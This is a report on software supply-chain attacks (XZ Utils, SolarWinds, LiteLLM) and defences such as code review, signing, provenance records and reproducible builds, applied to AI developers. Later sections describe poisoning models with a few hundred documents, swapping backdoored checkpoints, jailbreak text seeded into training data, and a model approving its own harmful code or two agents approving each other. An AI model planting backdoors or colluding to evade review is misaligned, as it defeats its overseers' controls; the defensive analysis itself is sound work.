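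Debian reverted to an older version on 28 March and stopped its builds two days later to reinstall its build machines. GitHub suspended both maintainers' accounts but restored Collin's on 2 April, and he released a clean version on 29 May. Eight malicious commits remain in the repository's history, but Collin considers them harmless without the trigger. In August 2025, the security company Binarly found the complete backdoor still present in at least 35 ready-made Linux system images on a public download site.

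### Who was responsible

*Half a Second*, a book about the case (Mastronardi, 2026; last updated July 2026), states that nobody has ever identified the attacker. Tan's account added the malicious files, and Tan signed the tarballs, but any further claim about the attacker is inference.

The backdoor may have been the work of several people, or of one person operating all the accounts. The list of authors that comes with XZ Utils, in a copy published by FreeBSD, now attributes the backdoor to Tan "and the team behind him", but gives no evidence for a team. The most obvious candidate for an accomplice is Hans Jansen, who supplied a feature that the backdoor needed, returned nine months later to promote the backdoored release, and has otherwise left no trace online, though Przymus and Durieux leave open whether the original patches were a genuine improvement.

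Attempts to locate Tan from the time zones recorded in commits have produced little. In *Analysis on who is Jia Tan, and who he could work for*, Colomar (2024) corrected an earlier analysis after realising that some apparent clues probably came from Tan reprocessing Collin's commits. Collin's review gives similarly mundane explanations. For example, Tan had put one supposedly suspicious commit in Collin's name by agreement, because Collin had done much of the work. Time zones are weak evidence anyway, since they come from the settings on the author's own computer.

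The attack's patience and skill led many observers to suspect a government. The security researcher Dave Aitel thought it fitted the pattern of APT29, a group that researchers associate with the SVR, the Russian agency that the United States blamed for SolarWinds. But this is based on similar methods, and no public evidence connects Tan to the SVR or any government.

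## What code review can and cannot catch

In code review, someone other than the author reads a proposed change to the source code and accepts it, asks for corrections or rejects it. Software companies once did this in formal inspection meetings. Most now use a lighter method, in which the reviewer reads the changed lines on a screen when convenient and writes comments (Braz, Aeberhard and colleagues, 2022, *Less is More*).

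Reviewers mostly look for mistakes. Braz, Fregnan and colleagues (2021), in *Why Don't Developers Detect Improper Input Validation?*, cite a study of Chromium, the project behind Google's browser, in which only about one per cent of review comments concerned possible security flaws. A reviewer who is looking for mistakes can assume that the author wants the code to work. Against deliberate tampering that assumption fails, and review needs three conditions to have much chance:

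1. **The build uses exactly what the reviewer read.** Otherwise an attacker can put the harmful part somewhere else.
2. **The reviewer is independent of the author.** An attacker who can approve the change, or control the person who does, faces no review at all.
3. **The harmful part is legible.** The reviewer must be able to work out what it does by reading it.

### How the two attacks got past review

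The SolarWinds attack broke the first condition. The company's programmers could have read every line in the repository without finding the malicious code, because SUNSPOT inserted it only on the build machine.

Code review did not catch the XZ Utils backdoor for three reasons. The trigger was only in the release tarball, so people reading the repository could not see it. Jia Tan did not need anyone else's approval to add the hidden code or publish the releases. The hidden code was in binary test files, which look like noise to a human reader.

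A careful reviewer probably could not have spotted a problem by looking at the test files, since a file meant to test how a program handles damaged data ought to look damaged. A reviewer could have asked what the files were for, since none of the tests in version 5.6.0 used them, as Andres Freund pointed out in his report. A reviewer could also have asked for the program that generated them, but Tan could have answered by pointing to the project's old note about handmade test files. *Timeline of the xz open source attack* concludes that Tan took advantage of this to add files that nobody would review carefully.

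According to the same timeline, Arch Linux switched from the tarball to the repository to build version 5.6.1 on 28 March 2024, the day of Freund's private warning, and Haiku, another operating system, made a similar change two days later. Building from the repository restores the first condition, but it would not stop a maintainer who put the trigger there too.

Tan's sabotage of the Landlock check is a more worrying case for review, because it was a small change to readable text in the public repository. The build script checks whether a computer supports Landlock by trying to compile a short test program. If the program fails to compile, the script treats Landlock as missing. Tan added a stray character that made it fail every time. The repository lists Lasse Collin as the committer. Cox thinks Collin probably missed the error, though someone may have forged the entry. If Cox is right,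 an independent reviewer accepted the sabotage even though it was visible in the change.

Apart from that one character, the attackers succeeded by keeping their code away from reviewers, so neither attack shows how well reviewers detect hostile code when they see it.

### The "hypocrite commits" experiment

Wu and Lu, two researchers at the University of Minnesota, tried to find out what code review can catch by sending bad patches to the Linux kernel, the core of the Linux operating system. *On the Feasibility of Stealthily Introducing Vulnerabilities in Open-Source Software* calls these patches "hypocrite commits", small changes that fix a minor fault and in doing so create a serious one.

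Wu and Lu concentrated on use-after-free bugs, in which a program releases a piece of memory and then keeps using it. An attacker who gets other data into that memory in the meantime may be able to take over the program. The bug requires code that releases the memory, code that uses it, and an order of events in which the use comes second. Wu and Lu searched the kernel for places where only one of these three conditions was missing. Their software listed more than 5,500 candidates. They read 200 of them, chose three, and wrote a patch of fewer than five lines for each. One patch just added an error message, but the message used an object that another part of the kernel might already have released.

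In August 2020, Wu and Lu sent the buggy patches from a Gmail account that did not reveal who they were. According to *Clarifications on the “hypocrite commit” work (FAQ)* (Wu and Lu, 2020), their safeguard was to point out the bug as soon as a maintainer replied that a patch looked good, ask the maintainer not to apply it and supply a correct patch.

Maintainers accepted none of the paper's buggy patches, though not always because they had spotted the bug. The paper implies that they approved all three of its patches, but the University of Minnesota's *Statement from Computer Science & Engineering confirming Linux Technical Advisory Board findings* (2021) counts four, one of them valid, and says that all four were stopped at the review stage. The valid patch was correct only because the researchers had made a mistake in trying to insert a bug, according to an LWN passage quoted by destinyland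 in *Linux Stops Reverting Most University of Minnesota Patches, Admits Good Faith*.

The kernel's advisory board found that its review had "worked as intended", according to TechRadar's *Linux review board says rogue researchers did not successfully insert buggy patches*. But the board also said that developers had "caught, or ignored" the bad patches, and developers can ignore a patch without noticing its bug. The experiment involved three patches, which were rejected for mixed reasons, so it supports neither the researchers' claim that the attack is practical nor the board's confidence in review.

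The paper's other measurement is more useful. Wu and Lu collected use-after-free bugs that people had submitted to the kernel by accident between January 2015 and August 2020, and divided the number that reviewers caught by the number caught plus the number missed:

| Type of bug | Share that reviewers caught |
|---|---|
| Baseline | 56.6% |
| In code that runs only after an error | 42.0% |
| Memory reached under a second name | 38.4% |
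| Memory released as a side effect | 36.3% |
| Depends on the timing of two tasks running at once | 19.4% |

These figures are upper limits, because the missed bugs include only those that someone has since found. One patch in the paper looked like a routine fix to error handling but left a flaw in the kernel for five years. An attacker would presumably get more bugs past review than these developers, who weren't trying to hide anything, by choosing the types of bug that reviewers miss most often.

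Wu and Lu never published the paper at the conference that had accepted it. In December 2020, Sarah Jamie Lewis and other security researchers sent the conference's chairs a letter, *Ethics concerns about paper accepted for publication*, objecting that the study had experimented on open-source developers. Wu and Lu replied that they had studied a process, not individuals, and that the university's ethics board had exempted the work. They admitted that they had not gone to the board at the start and had wasted maintainers' time.

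The dispute grew in April 2021, when another Minnesota researcher sent kernel developers poor patches, which they mistook for a continuation of the experiment. The researcher had produced the patches in good faith with an experimental bug-finding tool. Wu and Lu (2021) withdrew the paper on 26 April, writing that they should have obtained the community's consent and did not want their method to become a model for others.

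In the comments under LWN's *The TAB report on the UMN affair* (2021), one of the researchers who had complained argued that such an experiment is unethical if it causes any harm without consent, including wasted time, and that this one also relied on deceiving people. Another commenter thought it absurd to compare a bad patch with medical experiments, and pointed out that a real attacker would not have confessed. Both points seem right. An organisation can get most of the benefit without deceiving outsiders if its leaders approve a test in advance, as Wu and Lu eventually recommended.

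### How often reviewers spot planted flaws

Experiments with volunteers avoid the ethical problem and allow larger samples. In a 2021 experiment by Braz and colleagues, 146 people, most of them professional developers, reviewed about 140 lines of code for managing employees' holidays. Some reviewed a version with a well-known flaw that let a user insert commands into a database query, and the rest reviewed a version that accepted a negative number that would benefit the user. The researchers then told everyone who had missed the flaw that there was one and let them look again.

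In the 2022 experiment, 150 participants reviewed code that contained two planted flaws: an error message that revealed sensitive information and an outdated method of scrambling passwords. Some participants received no special instructions, and others were asked at the start to look for security problems.

| Planted flaw | Found in an ordinary review | Found with a prompt about security |
|---|---|---|
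| Commands in a database query (2021) | 52 of 80 | 65 of 80, after a second look |
| Negative number accepted (2021) | 14 of 66 | 21 of 66, after a second look |
| Revealing error message (2022) | 1 of 33 | 19 of 41 |
| Outdated password method (2022) | 7 of 33 | 25 of 41 |

Reviewers' expectations matter a great deal. Many participants could recognise the flaws but were not looking for them, and some said that they were checking the code's structure or assumed that someone else would handle security. Giving participants a checklist did not measurably help more than simply asking them to look for security problems. Even so, about two thirds of those given the negative-number flaw never found it, although they knew that something was wrong with a short piece of code. Unlike regular reviewers, the volunteers did not know the project, but nobody had disguised the flaws.

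AI reviewers now do much better. *CyberDual* (2026) tested three of them on the same attacks, planted in real software projects, and they caught 85, 88 and 91 per cent. An automated detector described in *Not In My Git Yard* (2026) caught an average of 90 per cent of backdoors when it examined individual code changes and 83 per cent when it examined releases. Checking releases is valuable because it covers files that exist only in the tarball. The detector raised false alarms on 0.2 per cent of harmless changes. In a project with 10,000 changes a year and one backdoor, that would mean about 20 false alarms a year, few enough for someone to investigate each one.

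Catching nine attacks in ten is enough only if a failed attempt has consequences for the attacker. If a reviewer has an independent 91 per cent chance of catching each attempt, an attacker who tries ten times has a probability of 1 − 0.91¹⁰, or about 61 per cent, of getting at least one through. An outsider with a supply of fake accounts might manage ten attempts, while an employee who would lose their job after one failure gets a single attempt with a 9 per cent chance of success.

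### Code and instructions at AI developers

The code and settings that control a training run are ordinary text, so a developer can meet all three conditions for them. It must make sure that the training machines run the approved version, that nobody can approve their own changes, and that reviewers have time to read what they approve.

The last two are getting harder as AI writes most of the code at leading developers. Banerjee and Aarne cite Boris Cherny, the creator of Anthropic's programming tool Claude Code, who reported that AI wrote all the code he contributed in December 2025. People cannot read code as fast as AI systems write it, so AI systems review some of it too. If the same model writes and reviews a change, the review is hardly independent, because whatever led the model to write harmful code could also lead it to approve that code. A different model, preferably from another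 company, would be a better reviewer, but two models trained on much the same text may still miss the same things.

Human reviewers seem to look harder at AI-written changes that relate to security. *Security in the Age of AI Teammates* (2026) found that projects on GitHub accepted 61.5 per cent of AI agents' security-related changes, against 77.3 per cent of their other changes. Reviewers also took longer over the security-related changes and discussed them more. This is sensible, but it gives attackers a reason to make their changes look unrelated to security, as Tan did by disguising hidden code as test data.

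The clearest public failures of review at an AI developer involve two changes to the system prompt of Grok, xAI's chatbot. A system prompt is the set of written instructions that the company places before every conversation. In February 2025, users found that the prompt told Grok to ignore sources accusing Elon Musk or Donald Trump of spreading misinformation. Igor Babuschkin, a co-founder of xAI, said that an employee had made the change without asking anyone, and the company reversed it. In May, Grok began bringing up claims of "white genocide" in South Africa in unrelated conversations. xAI said that someone had changed the prompt without authorisation and circumvented its review process. It promised to publish Grok's prompts and to add checks to stop employees changing them without review.

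The public has only xAI's account of what happened, and a company has an obvious motive to blame one employee for an embarrassing instruction. But if that account is accurate, review failed because an employee could change the live product without it, not because reviewers overlooked something difficult. A system prompt is short and in plain English, about as legible as any part of an AI product can be. Outsiders noticed both changes from Grok's behaviour or from the prompt itself. A change to training code that planted a backdoor in the weights would have no such obvious effect.

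### Screening training data

Developers can't review training data the way they review code. Even Olmo 3's post-training data, a small fraction of the total, would take one person roughly two centuries to read nonstop. Software therefore screens the data, and people look at samples.

Reviewers can judge the general quality of a collection by reading a sample, but they are unlikely to find a few harmful documents that way. Banerjee and Aarne report that Anthropic researchers needed only 250 malicious documents to plant a backdoor in models of various sizes, up to 13 billion weights. If a collection of ten billion documents contains 250 malicious ones and reviewers read 10,000 documents chosen at random, the chance that they see any of the 250 is about 1 in 4,000.

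Automatic screening examines every training document. It can also reject documents on much weaker evidence than a code reviewer needs to reject a patch, because a developer loses almost nothing by discarding a harmless document, while a reviewer has to justify rejecting a useful patch.

Whether screening meets the three conditions depends on how the developer organises it. The developer can record the hashes of the screened files, check that training uses those files, and keep the people who write the filters separate from those who supply the data. The main obstacle is legibility. A sufficiently patient reviewer can work out what a line of code does from the rules of the programming language, but there are no comparable rules for predicting what a document will do to a model that trains on it along with billions of others. A person may understand every word of a document and still be unable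 to judge whether it is harmful.

Banerjee and Aarne describe how a security researcher known as Pliny the Liberator placed malicious text in public code repositories. The text entered the training data of the Chinese model DeepSeek R1 and let users bypass the model's safety restrictions. Balcells Obeso and colleagues, in *Automated Subtle Emergent Misalignment Research* (October 2026), found that harmful training data can pass safety screening. Screening is still worth doing because it removes crude attempts, but a developer learns much less about its data from screening than a company learns about its code from review.

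### Deterrence and the record

Defenders of review can reply that it is meant to do more than catch attacks. An attacker who must submit a change for review has to put it on record under some name, and may decide not to take that risk. If the attack succeeds anyway, the record helps investigators find out what else the attacker did.

A permanent record of code changes may deter attackers, and it can help investigators after an attack. The SolarWinds intruders went to great trouble to avoid changing the repository, perhaps because a change there would have left a permanent trace. Tan worked on XZ Utils for more than two years before planting the backdoor. After Freund exposed it, the public record was very useful. Cox published his timeline three days later, and Collin could go through Tan's changes one by one. After the Minnesota affair, kernel developers used their records to re-examine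 the university's earlier contributions. A commenter on LWN counted 85 developers whom the advisory board thanked for this work.

But the record shows an account name, which may not lead to a person. Nobody knows who Jia Tan was. Kernel developers could search for patches from the university's addresses, but the deliberately bad patches had come from Gmail, so the developers depended on the researchers to identify them. Attackers can also exploit someone else's good reputation. *Attributing Open Source Contributions is Critical but Difficult* examined 50,328 important projects on GitHub and found that attackers could abuse the process for contributing in 85.9 per cent of them. It also found 573,043 email addresses that an attacker could claim in order to take credit for other people's past work. Developers can guard against impersonation by signing their changes, but 95.4 per cent of users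 had never done so.

Wu and Lu suggested that projects verify contributors' identities and that contributors promise not to introduce bugs on purpose. The promise would do little to deter an attacker. Verifying identities is a serious proposal, though it would drive away some honest volunteers.

An AI company knows who its employees are, so a record of who made each change should deter them more than it deters strangers on the internet. The record is a weaker deterrent against an intruder using a stolen account, because it would identify an innocent employee, and against a spy who plans to leave the country. An executive who can order an exception to the rules may not be deterred at all.

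AI agents are a harder case. The threat of dismissal or prison does not deter a model, so deterrence would have to work through the people who run it. The record could still show which model wrote each change, and a developer that discovered a harmful change could look up everything else the same model had written. That would do little to narrow the search at a company where the model writes most of the code.

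## What a signature on a release proves

People review code before a build starts, and the publisher signs the release after the build finishes. A valid signature is strong evidence that someone or something with access to the publisher's private key signed exactly these bytes, because nobody knows a practical way to forge a signature without the key. The signature doesn't show whether the bytes came from the source that people reviewed, whether the key's owner controlled the key at the time, or whether the owner is honest.

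SolarWinds' signature on the backdoored versions of Orion was genuine. The company's normal release process used its own key to sign a file that SUNSPOT had already altered. Customers who checked the signature correctly concluded that the update came from SolarWinds.

In the XZ Utils case, the attacker was apparently the key's owner. The signatures on versions 5.6.0 and 5.6.1 showed that the tarballs came from someone who held Jia Tan's key. Andres Freund asked whether an intruder had taken over Tan's computer, but the signatures could not settle this because a thief using the key would produce the same signatures as its owner.

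Signatures stop attackers who replace a file on a download server or alter it on the way to the user. That may be one reason both attackers used the slower method of inserting their code before the release was signed.

### Records of how a file was made

A provenance record gives a user something to check besides the publisher's approval. SLSA, the set of software security guidelines, has three levels for builds, which differ mainly in how hard it is to falsify the record:

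| SLSA build level | What it requires | Who could still falsify the record |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A record of how the publisher built the file | Almost anyone, since it needs no signature |
| 2 | A hosted build service makes and signs the record | Someone who can interfere with the service during a build |
| 3 | The service also isolates builds from one another and keeps its signing key away from the build's own instructions | Someone who controls the service itself |

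The user's software has to compare the build record with expected details, such as which repository the program comes from and which service built it. Checking only that a record exists achieves little, because a build from an attacker's repository can also have a valid record.

A level 2 or 3 record would have hindered the XZ Utils attack. If distributions had accepted only tarballs made by a hosted service from the public repository, Tan could not have added an altered file to the archive by hand. Tan could still have put the trigger in the repository, where other people would have had some chance of noticing it.

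The same record would have helped much less against SUNSPOT. It would have accurately listed the correct repository, the correct source version and SolarWinds' own build machine, and the product would still have contained a backdoor. Level 3 makes a build service harder to break into, but the service's records are no longer dependable after a break-in.

Researchers at New York University developed in-toto, a system in which a project's owner signs a plan that lists each build step and who may carry it out. Whoever performs a step signs a list of hashes of the files that went in and the files that came out. The user's software then checks that the files that left one step are the ones that entered the next. SLSA's provenance records use in-toto's format.

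A signed list of file hashes from in-toto would catch someone who altered Orion's source after the build machine had fetched it and before compilation began, but it would probably have missed SUNSPOT. The standard in-toto tool hashes the input files, runs the command, and then hashes the output files. SUNSPOT's altered source file was in place only while the command was running. The list would therefore have contained the hashes of the clean source file and the backdoored program, and nothing in it would have looked wrong.

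### Public logs and second approvers

Publishers often have to protect a private key for years, and a thief who copies it can sign files anywhere. Sigstore, a free signing service, lets them do without a permanent key:

1. The signer, which can be a person or an automated build, proves its identity through an existing account, for example with GitHub or Google.
2. Sigstore issues a certificate that links this identity to a newly made key. The certificate is valid for about ten minutes.
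3. The signer signs the file and discards the key.
4. Sigstore enters the signature in a public log. Outsiders can detect any later attempt to change or delete an entry.

People call this keyless signing, although a key exists for a few minutes. There is no old key for a thief to steal. A publisher that monitors the log can also find signatures in its name that it did not make, but only after the signing. Monitoring would not have revealed the SolarWinds or XZ Utils attacks, because the log would have contained the entries that everyone expected.

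An older measure is two-person approval, which prevents anyone from changing the source or publishing a release until a second authorised person agrees. The top level of SLSA's separate requirements for source code includes such a rule. It is the only one of these measures aimed directly at a lone infiltrator or insider. It would have required Tan to get Lasse Collin's approval for the test files and for each release. Collin might have given it, or Tan might have got a friendlier account, such as Hans Jansen's, appointed as a third maintainer who could approve them instead.

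| Measure | Thief with a copied signing key | Intruder on the build machine | Infiltrator or insider acting alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary signature | Does not stop | Does not stop | Does not stop |
| Provenance record | Stops, if users check it and the thief cannot run the official build | Does not stop | Stops only additions made outside the repository |
| Public signing log | Exposes afterwards, if the owner is watching | Does not stop | Does not stop, but preserves evidence |
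| Two-person approval | Does not stop, if the signature is all that users check | Does not stop | Stops, unless the attacker also controls the second account |

No measure in the table stops an intruder on the build machine. Two of the measures depend on the attacker lacking further access, such as the right to run the official build or a second account. In October 2026 an attacker gained both kinds of access.

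### LiteLLM's first compromise

LiteLLM is an open-source program that lets developers use more than 100 AI models through one interface. JFrog's *Popular litellm Python package is the latest victim* puts the package's lifetime downloads at over 480 million. Organisations often give LiteLLM the access keys for all the AI services they pay for, which makes it an obvious target for thieves.

LiteLLM suffered two attacks in 2026. The March attack began with Trivy, a security scanner that the project ran in its build pipeline. According to JFrog, the pipeline always installed the newest version of Trivy without checking its hash. When attackers published a malicious version, the pipeline downloaded and ran it. According to an advisory circulated by Openwall (2026), this exposed an access token, which works like a password. The attackers used the token to upload two malicious releases to PyPI,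 the public index of Python packages.

The attackers bypassed LiteLLM's source code and its build. LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026) found that nobody had pushed malicious code to the main branch, the source from which the project makes its releases. Anyone who compared the package with its source could have seen the difference. According to LiteLLM's *Security Townhall Updates* (2026), the compromised releases were available for about 40 minutes.

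LiteLLM announced a rebuilt pipeline on 30 March. *April Townhall Updates* (Dholakia and Jaffer, 2026) lists the aims as limiting what each package could access, keeping fewer secrets in the pipeline, avoiding compromised packages and reducing the risk of tampering with releases. LiteLLM began running the stages of its pipeline in isolated environments, so that one bad component could not reach everything, and gave users a way to verify releases independently. The security company Penligent also lists image signing and trusted publishing among the changes. Under trusted publishing, PyPI accepts a package only from a particular automated pipeline, which gets a short-lived credential for each upload, so the project doesn't need a permanent upload token that an attacker could steal.

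These were sensible responses to the March attack, and other projects had adopted some of them. Mozilla.ai, which makes a competing product, wrote in *Hardening Your LLM Dependency Supply Chain* that it publishes only through its pipeline, so that "a compromised developer account cannot be used to publish a malicious package". This prevents an attacker from uploading a package directly, but the attacker could still publish one through the pipeline if the compromised account can issue commands to it.

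### The release of 21 October

*The attack chain behind the v1.107.0 LiteLLM release* (Jensen and Wang, 2026) traces the second attack to a mistake on 27 May, when someone at LiteLLM committed a settings file to a public repository. The file contained the master key to a copy of the LiteLLM Agent Platform, an experimental tool with which AI agents propose changes to code on GitHub. Staff soon noticed, overwrote the commit and listed the exposed keys for cancellation, but they never cancelled the master key.

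The platform needed access to GitHub to propose changes, and LiteLLM had given it an unrestricted token belonging to the owner of the company's GitHub organisation. GitHub normally requires owners to confirm their identity again before sensitive actions, but it does not require this of someone using such a token.

On 10 October, more than four months after the leak, the attacker used the master key to enter the platform and took the owner's token. To collect other people's tokens, the attacker then added temporary branches to LiteLLM's internal repositories, with instructions that made the automated build system send out any secrets it could reach. This produced tokens for two engineers with maintainer rights. The Hacker News' *Leaked LiteLLM Master Key Let Attackers Steal GitHub Tokens* (2026) dates these commits to a single minute that evening and reports that the attacker deleted the run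 records minutes later. Nobody at LiteLLM seems to have noticed. Zanki (2026), in *New Evidence Shows LiteLLM Secret-Stealing Workflows Ran*, reconstructed this stage only after the malicious release was published.

The attacker then tried to alter the separate repository that controls releases so that it would fetch LiteLLM's code from somewhere else. The attacker had access to several accounts, so one could propose a change and another could approve it. But this repository tightly restricted who could approve changes, and the attempt failed. So the attacker used the owner's token to switch off the restrictions and make the change. The pipeline now took its source from "Berri-AI/litellm" instead of the genuine "BerriAI/litellm".

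The attacker's last obstacle was LiteLLM's approval process for releases. Normally, an authorised engineer started a release and a special account approved it, and that account worked only from a physical device in the company's office. Earlier that week, LiteLLM had relaxed this rule to let any two engineers start and approve a release between them, because it wanted to publish more often for a while. The attacker used one stolen token to start a release and another to approve it.

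LiteLLM later wrote that its own pipeline had "built, signed and published" the malicious version. *Compromised LiteLLM 1.107.0 on PyPI Installs a Credential Stealer and Backdoor* (Singh, 2026) reports that both pieces of malware ran every time Python started on the victim's machine, whether or not the user's program used LiteLLM.

The malicious package appeared on PyPI at about 11:40 UTC. Lidor Machluf, a researcher at the security company Upwind, reported it at 12:06, and LiteLLM's staff learned of it shortly before 13:00, which was before six in the morning in California. PyPI froze the release at 13:23, after it had been up for more than twice as long as the March releases, despite the stronger pipeline. The last affected Docker images, which are ready-to-run copies of the program, stayed up until 14:20.

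### What the March hardening missed

The March improvements protected the route from the pipeline to PyPI. In October the attacker took over the accounts that controlled what the pipeline built and used them to run it. Isolated build stages and short-lived upload credentials do little to stop someone who can start an official release.

The owner's token was at least as serious a mistake as the uncancelled key, which Jensen and Wang emphasise most. A tool that only proposes changes doesn't need the power to override every rule in the organisation, and a restricted token would have given the attacker far less power. The agent platform may not have existed in March. LiteLLM opened it to public preview on 8 May, so the company probably added this route into its pipeline after it finished the hardening.

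Relaxing the approval rule made the attack less conspicuous, but the attack may have been possible anyway. Jensen and Wang point out that someone with the owner's token could have relaxed or removed the rule. They believe the attacker used separate tokens to avoid conspicuous entries in the audit logs. A strict rule would have forced the attacker to leave more of those entries. But the attacker had already left some by overriding the protection on the release repository, between 10:08 and 11:08 UTC according to The Hacker News. An alarm then would have given LiteLLM half an hour to an hour and a half to respond before the release, if someone had been awake.

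The attack also shows that requiring two approvals may be no safer than requiring one. Suppose an attacker has a 1 in 20 chance of stealing any one engineer's token. If the engineers keep their tokens in separate places, the chance of stealing two particular tokens is 1 in 400. If the same build system can reach both tokens, as it evidently could at LiteLLM, one theft yields both and the chance stays at 1 in 20. The account tied to a device in the office was a much better second approver, because a remote thief could not operate it with a copied token.

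An AI agent able to read the owner's token at LiteLLM could have done everything the thief did, though nobody has suggested that an agent misused it. A rule that counts accounts, not people, would also let two agents running the same model approve each other's work.

LiteLLM first responded by locking its public registries, removing all but one member from its GitHub organisation, and beginning to cancel all tokens for its internal systems and outside suppliers. On 23 October, it replaced the key that signs its Docker images. On 15 November, it announced that it had switched to keyless signing, starting with a test version of release 1.111.0.

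The switch to keyless signing removes a key that a thief could copy, but it wouldn't have stopped the October attack. Under the instructions reproduced in Releasebot's *liteLLM Release Notes* (2026), users check a December release by confirming that the signature came from a particular workflow on the main branch of LiteLLM's release repository. The October attacker had altered that repository, apparently on its main branch, since the change required overriding the branch's protection. If so, a keyless signature on version 1.107.0 would have carried the identity that users now look for.

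A provenance record might have done better if it listed the lookalike repository, because software comparing "Berri-AI" with "BerriAI" always detects the hyphen. The repository that such a record identifies most prominently is usually the one containing the build instructions, which in this case was genuine. The lookalike would have belonged in the list of other files that the build fetched, and SLSA requires only a best effort to make that list complete. A provenance record would have helped investigators more dependably. The attacker deleted LiteLLM's records of the release runs within about 15 minutes of publication, but could not have deleted an entry in Sigstore's public log. The certificate in that entry identifies the exact version of the build instructions that ran.

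### Signing a model

A published model is usually a folder containing the weights, often split across many files, along with settings, the file used to convert text into numbers, and sometimes program code. The signing library that Google, NVIDIA and HiddenLayer released through OpenSSF hashes every file in the folder and signs the list of hashes. To verify a model, the library recomputes the hashes and reports any file that has been changed, removed or added. Signing the whole folder matters because an attacker might find it easier to change a model's settings or code than its weights. Developers can sign with their own key or through Sigstore.

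Signing a model takes almost no computation compared with training it. A model with 16 billion weights, stored at two bytes each, takes up 32 gigabytes. A computer that hashes one gigabyte a second can hash the whole model in about half a minute, so a developer could easily sign every checkpoint as well as the final model.

Signed checkpoints protect against swapped weights. Suppose an employee can write to a company's checkpoint storage. After supervised fine-tuning ends, the employee trains a copy of the latest checkpoint a little further to give it a backdoor, then replaces the original with it under the same name. Reinforcement learning then starts from the altered weights, and the backdoor may well survive into the finished model, even though the training code, settings and data in the official record are all clean.

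The company can stop an employee from swapping in an altered checkpoint between training stages if the training machine signs each checkpoint as it saves it and the next stage loads only files with a valid signature. The altered copy has a different hash, so the old signature fails, and the employee can't make a new one without the training machine's key.

Developers can easily leave gaps in this scheme. One is the interval between checking a file and loading it, which resembles the interval that SUNSPOT exploited. A program that verifies a checkpoint on disk and then reads it again may load something else, so it should hash the same bytes that it loads into memory. An attacker could also substitute an older checkpoint that the company signed, perhaps one from before the model was trained to refuse dangerous requests. Its signature would still be valid, so the signed list must include the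 training run and step, and the next stage must check that both are the intended ones.

Converting a model, for example by quantisation, changes its files, so the original signature no longer covers them and someone has to sign the new ones. A record can state that the new files came from the originals, but users can't confirm this by comparing hashes.

Even without gaps, the signatures cover the weights only after training. If the attacker put the backdoor in through the training data or the training code, the signing machine will sign the backdoored checkpoint, just as SolarWinds' release process signed the backdoored Orion update. Customers of proprietary models get even less from signing, because they depend on the developer to check its own signatures before it loads the weights onto its servers.

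### Trusting whoever issues the record

A training provenance record could in principle cover the period before a release is signed, by linking hashes of the data, code and starting checkpoint to the resulting weights. Cesarano and Monperrus argued in April 2026 that such a record moves the need for trust to whoever issues it, rather than removing that need. If the developer issues the record, someone who doubts the developer's account of a training run still has to decide whether to believe a signed version of it.

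This description is hard to dispute, and it fits software as well. But moving trust can be worthwhile. A volunteer project that has GitHub build its releases and issue the records no longer asks users to trust a maintainer's own computer. GitHub has a professional security staff and no obvious reason to put a backdoor in a compression library. An attacker who wants a false record has to deceive or break into a second organisation. The LiteLLM attack shows the limit of this protection. Nobody had to break into GitHub, because its systems followed instructions from an apparently legitimate owner.

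The argument applies more strongly to AI developers. The developer usually controls the training software, storage and signing keys, so the company whose conduct is in question also issues the record. Outsiders also can't reliably detect a false record by examining the weights, so a false claim about which data went into a model might go undetected indefinitely.

Records could still help inside the company. If one team trains models and another controls the signing keys, a researcher who tampers with a run also has to falsify a record that belongs to the other team. This separation helps against a single insider, but much less against an executive with authority over both teams or an AI agent that administers both teams' machines.

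An outside issuer would be better. Many developers rent computers from cloud companies, which could sign statements about what ran on those machines, and chip makers can build hardware that signs such statements itself. Some cloud companies are also large investors in the developers they serve, so they may not be independent. Whoever the issuer is, a signed statement does not show that the training data is safe. If a data set contains 250 malicious documents, an honest issuer will accurately record the hash of the whole set, including those documents.

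## Reproducible builds and independent rebuilding

Signatures and provenance records cannot show whether the build machine turned the approved source into the file it should have. The direct check is to build the same source again on a different machine and compare the two files. If an intruder has tampered with only one of the machines, the files will differ. But the comparison is useful only if two clean builds produce identical files, and many build processes don't do this by default.

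A build is usually defined as reproducible if anyone with the same source code, build environment and build instructions can recreate bit-for-bit identical copies of the artifacts. This definition appears in *reproduce.debian.net*, Levsen's (2026) slides for Debian developers. The software's authors or distributors specify which parts of the environment must match, such as the compiler version.

A merely repeatable build runs the same steps under the same controlled conditions but may still produce a slightly different file each time. The Linux distribution NixOS controls its build environments very strictly, which makes identical results much more likely. But one of its developers, RaitoBezarius (2024), writes in *NixOS designed to be reproducible* that NixOS does not require them. Signing a release does not make it reproducible either. SolarWinds signed every release of Orion, but nobody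 outside the company could have recreated any of them.

Levsen also warns against expecting too much. If the source contains a security flaw, every identical copy of the program will contain it too.

### Why two clean builds differ

If the backup program from the start of this report displays its build date and time, two people who compile it one second apart get files that differ by a single character and therefore have completely different hashes. Levsen's list of common causes of differences between builds lists timestamps six times, build paths twice, and then "all the rest".

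| Cause | What happens | Usual remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Timestamps | A tool writes the current time into the file | Give every tool the same fixed date, usually that of the last change to the source |
| File paths | The compiler records the folder it worked in, which may include a user's name | Build in a folder with a standard name, or have the compiler substitute one |
| File order | A disk lists the same files in a different order on another machine, and a tool packs them in that order | Sort the names first |
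| Parallelism | Several tasks run at once, and a tool joins their results in the order they finish | Join the results in a fixed order, or run that step as a single task |

Many build tools now read the fixed date from a setting called SOURCE_DATE_EPOCH. Other causes are more obscure. The monthly report from Reproducible Builds (2026), the project that coordinates this work across distributions, describes a case from February 2026. A developer found that the sound files in GNOME's clock program had a new serial number after every build, and fixed this by switching to a different audio converter.

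The project also maintains tools for finding and fixing such problems. Disorderfs presents files in a scrambled order, so that a build that depends on the order fails in testing rather than years later. Diffoscope unpacks two files that should be identical and shows where they differ. Strip-nondeterminism removes data known to vary between builds from a finished build.

### From Bitcoin to Debian

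The developers of Bitcoin's main program began using reproducible builds in 2011. A backdoored version could have stolen users' money, and the developers did not want to depend on one person's computer. Several of them therefore built each release separately, in identical virtual machines, and published signed hashes of their results. The developers of Tor Browser, an anonymous web browser, adopted the same method in 2013. In both projects, an attacker who took over one developer's machine, or threatened its owner, could no longer alter a release without the other developers noticing.

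These were single programs, but Jérémy Bobbio, a Debian developer known as Lunar, wanted to do the same for an entire operating system. *Reproducible builds in language package managers* (2026) reports that 24 per cent of Debian's packages were reproducible in September 2013 and 67 per cent by January 2014, after developers had fixed the most common problems in shared tools. Progress was much slower after that. In controlled tests, about 96 per cent of the packages in Debian's latest stable version, trixie, are reproducible.

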